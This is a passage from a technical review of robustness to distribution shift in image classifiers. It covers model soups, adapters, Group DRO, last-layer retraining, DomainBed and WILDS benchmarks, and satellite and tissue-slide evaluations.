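The two best single models are half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart under shift, so choosing one is partly a matter of luck. The greedy soup improved both scores without using any shifted images. It also did about as well under shift as averaging the models' outputs, which requires running every model on every image.

For a soup of two models, the 2022 study derives an approximation for the difference in loss between averaging weights and averaging outputs. Leaving out a calibration factor, it is

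L_weights − L_outputs ≈ ½·a(1 − a)·[−d²L_weights/da² + E Var(Δf)],

where Δf is the difference between the two models' class scores, and the variance is over classes, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities. If the loss along the line between the models is bowl-shaped, the first term favours the soup. The second always favours averaging outputs, but it is small when the models give similar scores or the soup is confident. The approximation worked poorly for models trained with a high learning rate, which end up far from their starting point. Error can then rise sharply between two models, and a uniform soup that includes them suffers.

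It is less clear which models to combine. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging brought a larger advantage when the two fine-tuning updates pointed in more different directions. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) merged all 2,415 pairs from 70 of the CLIP models in Wortsman and colleagues' study and found the reverse. Gains came from well-aligned pairs, and many other merges lowered both accuracies. The first study compared the merged model with the average accuracy of the pair, while the second compared it with the better of the two, which is harder to beat when one model is poor. The second study also used the Model Stock rule, which multiplies the average update by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the updates. At c = 0.1, this keeps only 18% of the average update and moves the model most of the way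 back to the pretrained weights, so the rule may account for some of the losses.

### Adapters and unfamiliar domains

When developers have only a few labelled images per class, they often freeze CLIP and train a small adapter. CLIP-Adapter computes a correction A(x) to the image features x and uses x + r·A(x), rescaled to length 1. The residual ratio r has much the same role as the mixing weight a in WiSE-FT. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) trains several adapters with random settings and averages their corrections. Placing the adapters' hidden layers side by side gives one larger adapter whose output is exactly this average, so the soup doesn't require the models to lie in the same low-error region.

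Using four labelled images per class and the large CLIP model, the Soup-Adapter scored 78.7% on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for the average single adapter and 76.5% for zero-shot CLIP. It beat the single adapters on all four shifted sets but scored 0.5 to 1 point below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so averaging recovered only part of the accuracy lost through adaptation.

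All these remedies get their robustness from the zero-shot model, whose training data probably included the image styles used in the tests. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for less familiar images. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, ranked by how much their images and class names differed from ImageNet's. On the datasets that differed most, every method that updated the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP, while methods that trained only a small addition to the network gained a point or two.

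They also tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet by training its encoder until a classifier could not easily tell those images from random noise. This only partly worked, lowering accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.9% to 45.5%. They then fine-tuned this model on ImageNet with several methods, including their own, CLIP-DCA.

Unlike DANN, which removes information about the domain from the features, CLIP-DCA keeps it and tries to stop the classifier from using it. It adds a second output layer that learns to match images to descriptions of their style, using 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. To separate the class output from the style output, training also minimizes the sum of squared correlations between their matching entries.

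| Model, after forgetting | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.8% | 41.8% | 30.7% | 18.2% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8% | 58.4% | 34.7% | 15.0% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with extra captioned images | 70.6% | 59.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% | 57.5% |
| WiSE-FT | 72.9% | 61.3% | 40.0% | 9.4% | 43.0% |
| CLIP-DCA, with extra captioned images | 75.1% | 63.9% | 42.2% | 22.9% | 62.2% |

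WiSE-FT still helped on ImageNet-V2 and sketches, but on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R it fell about 9 points below the zero-shot model. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because this version of WiSE-FT used a separate linear classifier while ordinary fine-tuning kept CLIP's text encoder. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that averaging with the original weights helps less when the original model has learned less about the new domain. The comparison did not include LP-FT or model soups.

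CLIP-DCA did best, averaging 52.1% across the 33 datasets, but much of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from the generated, captioned images. Adding these images to ordinary fine-tuning raised its average from 43.6% to 49.0%. The images may also have reintroduced styles like those in ImageNet-R, since their list of styles includes pixel art.

### Choosing a without labelled shifted images

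Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 when a developer knows nothing about the new domain. Choosing the a that does best on held-out reference images ignores the shift. In *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024), a CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 51.0% on the five shifted sets when the researchers chose a using reference images, compared with 55.0% when they used the test labels to find the best a for each set.

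They then let a vary from image to image. With the labels, they set

a(x) = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models give to the correct class. This reached 60.6%, though the figure is flattering because the formula uses the answer. DaWin replaces this information with the entropy of each model's prediction, which needs no labels, and gives more weight to the model with the lower entropy. To avoid building a new network for every image, it groups images with similar values of a. Oh and colleagues report a gain of 4.5% under shift over the strongest competing method. As with Tent, the danger is a model that is confident and wrong, since DaWin would then favour the worse of the two.

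MonoSoup, a method from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, needs neither labels nor test images. It splits the change that fine-tuning made to each layer into a few strong directions and many weak ones, then calculates a separate weight for each part based on how the change is spread among the directions. Deleting the weak directions lowered both reference and shifted accuracy, even when the strong ones held 95% of the change's squared size. MonoSoup improved average shifted accuracy by about 1% for the strongest starting model and by up to 8% for weaker ones. Because it uses only the model's weights, its result is the same whatever domain comes next. For a developer who expects images unlike anything on the web, neither MonoSoup nor a = 0.5 guarantees that moving back towards the zero-shot model will help.

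## Which failures remain after pretraining, and what corrects them?

A fine-tuned model that keeps all the robustness of its pretraining can still fail on familiar kinds of image. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of image missing from the fine-tuning data but doesn't remove the biases the model learns from that data. By this rule, pretraining should help a model fine-tuned on daytime photographs work at night, but it shouldn't help a model that has learned from its fine-tuning data to tell cats from dogs by the background.

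### What the starting weights can change

The argument begins with logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights w. It computes a score w·x for each input x and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Training minimises

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))),

where y is the correct label. Suppose that the training inputs never vary in some directions, and that L has a minimum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a suitable step size then ends at

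ŵ = w\* + P⊥w_init.

The first part, w\*, depends only on the training data, because the loss has a single minimum in the directions spanned by the training inputs, and training reaches it from any starting weights. The second part is the component of the starting weights w_init that is orthogonal to every training input. Training can't change it, because each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input x.

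Suppose x₁ is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors, x₂ is 0 by day and 1 at night, and a label of +1 means "cat". All the training photographs were taken by day, and 90% of the indoor images and 10% of the outdoor ones show cats. The loss is lowest when the model gives an indoor image a 90% probability of showing a cat, which makes w₁ = ln 9, or about 2.2. w₂ keeps its starting value because x₂ is 0 in every training image.

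If a random start sets w₂ to 3, every outdoor photograph at night gets a score of −2.2 + 3 = 0.8, and the model labels it "cat". If pretraining sets w₂ to 0 instead, the score is −2.2 and the label is "dog", as it is by day. Pretraining can therefore correct the failure at night. But both models have the same w₁, so if the backgrounds reverse in daytime photographs, both are right only 10% of the time.

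The theorem applies to a single layer of weights trained on data that no linear model fits perfectly. Deep networks usually fit their training data perfectly, and fine-tuning can also change their features, so the rule needed testing on real networks.

### Testing the rule on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues created four shifts by altering ImageNet. The tints replaced a quarter of each pixel's value with a colour.

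| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | Random colours | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colours | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

The study trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch and tested it at many stages of training to fit the line against which effective robustness is measured. It then fine-tuned two pretrained ViT-B/32 models, one of them CLIP. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to both out-of-support shifts and almost none to the in-support shifts. Training the final layer before the rest of the network (LP-FT) did not change the in-support results.

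Pretraining did bring some effective robustness when 90% of the training images, rather than half, had their class's colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with random colours were then so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that pretraining helped the model learn from the few there were.

For natural shifts, they compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that other developers had pretrained on various datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had large effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none exceeded 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

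Natural test sets usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images, so the researchers divided three of them. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the shifted images, and used it to estimate how probable each shifted image was under the two distributions:

p_ref(x)/p_shift(x) = [P(ref | x)/P(shift | x)] · [P(shift)/P(ref)].

An image counted as in-support if this ratio was at least 0.2. For example, with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and about 50,000 sketches, if the classifier gives an image a 30% chance of coming from ImageNet, its ratio is (0.3/0.7) × (50,000/100,000) ≈ 0.21, just above the threshold.

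On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones. Reweighting the images to make both groups equally difficult reduced the difference, but it remained large. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low for both groups, perhaps because its images are harder rather than unfamiliar.

The in-support parts of ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R have only 162 and 588 images, so these estimates are rough. "Out-of-support" also means only outside the support of ImageNet, and many of the pretrained models had probably seen sketches and paintings in their web data. The flip test is better evidence of extrapolation, because upside-down photographs are presumably much rarer on the web.

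### Training for the worst group

Average accuracy can hide a bias, so researchers group the images by each combination of label and spurious feature and measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Its 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers also train models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can learn to treat being male as evidence against blond hair.

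Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ is the model's weights and n_g the number of training images in group g. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a group with 95% of the images and 2.0 on the other group, while a second model has a loss of 0.3 on both. The averages are about 0.2 and 0.3, so ordinary training prefers the first model. Group DRO prefers the second, whose worst loss is much lower.

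The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and shifts weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. In each round, it multiplies q_g by exp(η·L_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network using the weighted losses. For example, if two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 2.0, one round with η = 0.1 changes their weights to 0.45 and 0.55.

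Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training images, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, networks that memorised their training images had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on test images, with or without Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large weights more heavily. With a penalty 1,000 times the usual strength, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 37.8%.

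Small groups are easier to memorise, so the researchers also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Reweighting is a simpler method that weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Unlike Group DRO, it keeps these weights fixed, so it can't adjust if a group is easier or harder than its size suggests.

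### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and reweighting train the whole network to avoid the spurious feature, which may be unnecessary. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the test included mismatched backgrounds. But when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, even though it relied on the background when one was present.

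Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features and changes how the final layer uses them:

1. Train or fine-tune the network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final layer.
3. Take a held-out set of images and keep equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a new final layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps with ten balanced subsets and averaged the resulting layers. The table compares methods on ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. "Tuning" means choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty.

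| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group (average) | CelebA, worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) |
| Just Train Twice | Held-out images, for tuning | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| Reweighting | All training images, and held-out images for tuning | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) |
| Group DRO | All training images, and held-out images for tuning | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
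| DFR | Held-out images, for tuning and for the last layer | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |

Just Train Twice uses a first network to find difficult training images and gives them more weight when training a second. The reweighting figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, whose ordinary networks scored only 63.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, so small differences between rows are weak evidence that one method is better than another. DFR and Group DRO are about equally accurate, but DFR requires far fewer group labels and takes minutes to train once the features exist. Every correction lowered average accuracy, because the spurious feature helps on most images from the original distribution.

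Retraining the final layer with DFR can't recover a feature the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with an easy digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network's features contained too little information about the vehicle for a new final layer to identify it accurately. Retraining worked well when the digit predicted the label 99% of the time.

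Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

Some versions of last-layer retraining appear to work without group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining on held-out images helped when those images were more evenly divided among the groups than the training images, and did not help when the balance was the same. The researchers had first suspected that ordinary training gives all the training images of a class nearly the same features, which retraining on new images would undo,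 but they found little sign of this.

Methods without group labels can improve this balance indirectly. In CelebA, about 14% of the images show blond women and 1% blond men. If a developer samples blond and non-blond people equally often, the share of blond men rises to about 3%. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

β·exp(−γp),

where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct class, β corrects for class size and γ controls the emphasis on mistakes. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95 from the same class. Many of the images that the model gets wrong come from the small groups, so those groups gain influence.

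### Combining pretraining with debiasing

If pretraining and debiasing correct different failures, using both should correct more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images from WILDS. The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and each model was scored on the region where it was least accurate. A high score therefore required accuracy on later years and in regions with little training data. Pretraining with CLIP and debiasing by retraining the last layer each gave some effective robustness over ResNet-50s trained from scratch, and the combination gave the most.

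The researchers also recorded which of the baseline's mistakes each method usually corrected. Pretraining and DFR corrected mostly different images, and the combined model got most of both sets right. This is stronger evidence that the methods correct different kinds of mistakes than the combined model's higher score, which could have come from two methods that correct the same kind. In a second experiment, small photographs had a spurious tint and, at test time, an unfamiliar black border. The combination again had the highest shifted accuracy, but not the highest effective robustness. The corrections overlapped more in this test, where every image posed both problems.

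Pretraining can also reduce the number of images needed for debiasing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 portraits of women from CelebA and used an image-editing model to change each woman's hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. Because the model sometimes also altered eye colour or skin tone, they kept only the changes within the outline of the hair. Together, the original and edited portraits formed a set of 64 images, with age, hairstyle and other visible traits balanced across the two hair-colour classes.

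They fine-tuned CLIP on these 64 images and, for comparison, on the full CelebA training set. The model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness in worst-group accuracy. Those fine-tuned on 64 images had high accuracy and much higher effective robustness, averaged over 64 random choices of images. Models trained from scratch on edited portraits were also more robust than the trend, but were much less accurate, even with many more images.

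A model fine-tuned only on women can't learn from those images that men are rarely blond, but it then has to extrapolate to recognise men's hair colour. The pretrained model did this better than models trained from scratch that were about as accurate on women. A simpler fine-tuning set, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and no edited images, also worked, though less well. For many tasks, checking a few dozen images for bias is far more practical than checking a hundred thousand. The developer still has to know which differences should not affect the answer. Attribution maps, which mark the image regions behind a decision, may help.

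### How far the rule holds

The rule concerns effective robustness, so a better pretrained model can still raise worst-group accuracy. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 88.9% on the worst Waterbirds group for a large convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. It also cites 89.3% for a vision transformer. Both are far above the 74.9% of the ResNet-50 in the table. These gains are useful to a developer, and they are consistent with the rule because worst-group accuracy rose in line with average accuracy across many models.

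Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly studied full fine-tuning, which lets the biased data change every weight. A zero-shot model never learns from that data, so they expect averaging its weights with the fine-tuned model's, as WiSE-FT does, to help even against bias. Very light fine-tuning also preserved some of CLIP's robustness to the spurious tint, but gave lower accuracy on both distributions.

Even with frozen features, a new final layer can still learn to use the background. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) shows that pretrained features contain spurious information, and that removing it improves the worst-group accuracy of linear classifiers. Pretraining can also add a bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model that remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset with no tennis ball class, because it had been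 pretrained on ImageNet, which has one.

Newer work suggests that the choice of pretraining affects how much a model relies on its surroundings. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that, of three models with the same architecture, DINO relied least on regions outside the marked object. That comparison doesn't test whether the advantage survives fine-tuning on biased data, which is what the rule is about. Evidence on debiasing newer models is also limited. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for worst-group accuracy, but Hill and colleagues ran their image experiments on ResNet-50s.

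Some apparent biases may also have other causes. The CounterAnimals test set compares CLIP's accuracy on animals between common and uncommon backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar species, whereas earlier work mainly blamed the background. In such cases, balancing the backgrounds in the fine-tuning data would leave many of the errors uncorrected.

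## Which methods do best in controlled comparisons and in field data?

Developers of a new robustness method usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they may also have given it a larger network, stronger augmentation or more careful tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) removed these differences by introducing DomainBed, a software framework that gives every method the same networks, augmentation and number of tuning attempts.

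### Ordinary training in DomainBed

DomainBed tests domain generalisation on seven datasets. Two contain handwritten digits whose rotation or colour varies between domains. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs from different locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. Because there were no target images to train on, DANN and CORAL aligned the training domains with one another.

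Every method fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the five datasets without digits. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy on the held-out domains, averaged over the seven datasets, under three rules for choosing among the 20 models.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
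|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

None of the eight specialised methods in the study beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. They say some competing methods might also improve with the same changes.

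Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code, run with the seeds provided, tests different settings from those that produced the published results. The averages can also hide large drops in accuracy. Group DRO, with each domain treated as a group, scored 33.7% on DomainNet, compared with 41.2% for ordinary training.

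### Choosing a model without target labels

Ordinary training gained almost 2 points when the researchers chose its settings on the test domain, more than any specialised method gained over ordinary training. A developer without labels from the new domain can't choose settings this way. The choice can matter even more with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019.

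IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines an invariant predictor as one whose final classifier has the lowest possible loss, given its features, in all the domains at once. Finding one exactly is hard, so in practice developers minimise an approximation, which *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) writes as

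Σ_e [R_e(h) + α·‖dR_e(t·h)/dt‖²], with the derivative taken at t = 1.

Here R_e(h) is the average loss of model h in domain e, t multiplies all the model's scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive if scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in some domain, which means the final classifier isn't the best one for that domain.

Suppose a model has to sort digits into two classes. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Shape matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. A model that uses only colour should give the matching class a probability of 90% in the first domain and 80% in the second. Because it uses the same probability in both, it gives 85%, and its penalty is positive in each. A model that uses only shape gives 75%, which is right in both domains, so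 its penalty is zero. Added over the two domains, the colour model's loss is 0.85 and the shape model's is 1.12. The colour model's penalty is 0.015·α, so the shape model has the lower objective value only if α is above about 19.

The developer has to choose α. On held-out images from the training domains, the colour model is right 85% of the time and the shape model 75%, so choosing α by accuracy on these images leads to a small α and the colour model, which is right on only 10% of the test images. Holding out one whole training domain instead doesn't help, because the colour model is still more accurate there than the shape model. It also leaves only one domain for training, and the colour model has no penalty in a single domain.

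On Colored MNIST, the coloured digit dataset in DomainBed, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the training domains, averaged over the choice of test domain. When they chose the settings on the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. IRM can therefore find a better model on this dataset, but the usual practice of choosing settings on the training domains doesn't select it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless its designers also specify how to choose its settings.

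Outside Colored MNIST, IRM had little advantage even with the help of test labels. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a predictor can almost satisfy IRM's objective and match the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one on test data far enough from the training data.

### Adding unlabelled images in WILDS 2.0

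DomainBed gives its methods no images from the test domain. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested whether such images help. Their update, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, and five of those eight contain images. On each dataset, every method that used unlabelled data had the same examples.

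Besides iWildCam and Camelyon17, the image datasets include FMoW, PovertyMap and GlobalWheat. In FMoW, a model classifies land use in satellite images from later years and is scored on its worst region. In PovertyMap, it estimates household wealth from satellite images of countries not in its training data, and its score is the lower of its urban and rural correlations with the true values. In GlobalWheat, it locates heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The table gives scores on the shifted test sets.

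| Training | iWildCam (macro F1) | FMoW (accuracy) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | PovertyMap (correlation) | GlobalWheat (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no augmentation | 30.6 | 33.7 | 70.8 | 0.50 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 | 0.49 | – |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1 | 77.9 | 0.36 | – |
| DANN | 31.9 | 34.6 | 68.4 | 0.33 | – |
| Pseudo-labels | 30.3 | 33.7 | 67.7 | – | 42.7 |
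| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1 | 71.0 | 0.30 | – |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 0.42 | 49.3 |
| SwAV pretraining | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 | 0.45 | – |

Only Noisy Student and SwAV beat ordinary training with augmentation, and only on FMoW and Camelyon17. SwAV is a contrastive method that groups images into clusters and trains the network to put two views of an image in the same cluster. Noisy Student, a form of self-training, trains a teacher fully on the labelled images before using it to create pseudo-labels for the others. FixMatch creates new pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this may be what harmed FixMatch, since early pseudo-labels come from a model that has hardly learned the task.

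SwAV's 9.4-point gain on Camelyon17 is the clearest in the table. Noisy Student's 4.7-point gain is less certain, because the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs with different random starts. Augmentation alone added 11 points, so both methods' gains would have been much larger if measured against unaugmented training.

No method helped on the other three datasets. For iWildCam, the unlabelled photographs came from 3,215 other cameras, not from the test cameras, so the methods couldn't adapt directly to the new backgrounds. For PovertyMap and GlobalWheat, the methods did have images from the target domains, but both tasks differ from classification. Confidence thresholds for pseudo-labels make little sense when the model has to predict a number, and cropping a photograph of wheat can remove some of the objects the model has to find.

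The unlabelled images contained useful information. When Sagawa and colleagues supplied the true labels for them, the scores from ordinary training rose from 32.2 to 44.0 on iWildCam and from 34.8% to 58.7% on FMoW. The best adaptation method gained only 3 points on FMoW.

The failures are unlikely to come from faulty code, because every method except CORAL beat ordinary training when the same implementations were tested on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches. Success on a change of style is therefore weak evidence that a method will work at a new hospital or in a new country. The tuning was also fairly generous, because it used labelled images that a developer may not have, from validation domains separate from both the training and test domains.

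### Several shifts at once

Real shifts often combine a spurious feature with unfamiliar images or rare classes. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) created such combinations in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, using five datasets with labels for several attributes, such as hair colour and smiling in CelebA. By selecting the training images, they could make one attribute predict the label, make some values of another rare and leave out some values of a third. The test images contained all the values in equal proportions. With iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 added, the study covered 26 methods, 168 pairs of training and test sets and more than 100,000 trained models.

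Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. The exception was spurious features, which were already the hardest of the three types of shift, and adding other shifts to them lowered accuracy very little. Methods that helped with one type of shift tended to help with the others, including types they weren't designed for. The earlier *OoD-Bench* comparison found less consistency across types.

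The next table averages accuracy over the methods in each family. All the methods use a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, except the vision transformer and the zero-shot models. Pretraining here means starting from weights learned on ImageNet.

| Method family | Controlled sets, from scratch | Controlled sets, pretrained | Real sets, from scratch | Real sets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
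| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Standard augmentations | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Single-domain generalisation | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Debiasing | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| IRM and related methods | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary training, vision transformer | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |
| Zero-shot models | – | 82.3% | – | 32.2% |

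Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation did best overall. Results on the controlled datasets support this well, but results on the real datasets support it less. On the real datasets, pretrained models with standard augmentation beat the single-domain methods by only half a point, and several of those methods are elaborate ways of altering the training images. Without pretraining, augmentation did worse than ordinary training on the real datasets. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a pretrained vision transformer raised accuracy on these datasets by 9.3 points, more than the average augmentation did.

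The zero-shot models were two versions of CLIP and five systems that answer questions about images. On the controlled sets they were about as accurate as the trained models, but on the real sets even the best of them, GPT-4o, averaged only 45.2%. CLIP classified 50% of the tissue patches in Camelyon17 correctly, which is no better than guessing between two classes. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 scored 86% on a set of simple shapes with its best prompt and 49% with its worst. The averages in the table use each model's best prompt, so they overstate the accuracy to expect from a typical prompt.

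The zero-shot models had no training on these tasks, while the other models had trained on labelled tissue patches and labelled animals from the same projects, so the low zero-shot scores aren't evidence that these models lose accuracy when the distribution shifts. The results show that a general model can recognise faces and toys almost perfectly and still be useless for a specialised task. Newer general models may do much better, since the strongest ones in this study date from 2024.

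### Satellite images

Researchers now pretrain large networks on satellite images, partly because of doubts about web-trained models. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight of these geospatial models on 11 tasks, pairing each reference dataset with a shifted one that differed in source, time period, location, scale or sensor. The paper's abstract reports an average performance loss of 15 to 20%, and the project's website reports about 20%.

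Neither states whether the loss is relative or in percentage points. For a model with a reference score of 80%, a loss of 15 to 20 percentage points would leave 60 to 65%, while a relative loss of 15 to 20% would leave 64 to 68%. Either would be a serious drop for a model that maps crops or flood damage.

The size of the loss depended little on a model's architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. The geospatial models were about as robust as general vision models and models trained only on labelled images. Specialised pretraining may still raise accuracy on both distributions, as larger training sets did for ordinary ImageNet models, but it did not close the gap between them. No model was the most robust to every type of shift. Among the fully fine-tuned models, each of the top three came first on one or two types.

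Paired datasets from different projects usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to attribute a drop in performance to the sensor or the location alone. *RSPDBench* (2026) addresses this by degrading the same satellite image in controlled, physically realistic ways, though this is less informative about how a model will perform in a new country. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested models on five environmental tasks with images from around the world and found that pretraining tended to make them more robust when few labelled images were available.

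### Tissue slides

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve models pretrained on tissue slides with two ResNets. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recognise cancerous patches in four datasets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random cancerous patch a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

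One study simulated a shift by grouping patches with similar features and testing on groups that were absent from training. Compared with an ordinary random split, the average AUC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another, PanNuke. A drop of 0.23 would take a model from an AUC of 0.95 to 0.72. Some of the drop on PanNuke probably isn't due to the shift, because its ordinary split can put patches from one patient in both the training and test sets, which makes the score before the shift too high.

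The larger and medium-sized tissue models lost about 0.07 on average, while older or smaller ones and the ResNets lost up to 0.36. Model size correlated only weakly with AUC under shift (0.22), and accuracy stopped improving above about 600 million parameters. These results, unlike EarthShift's, give some support to domain-specific pretraining. However, the groups are a substitute for new hospitals, and real hospitals may differ in other ways.

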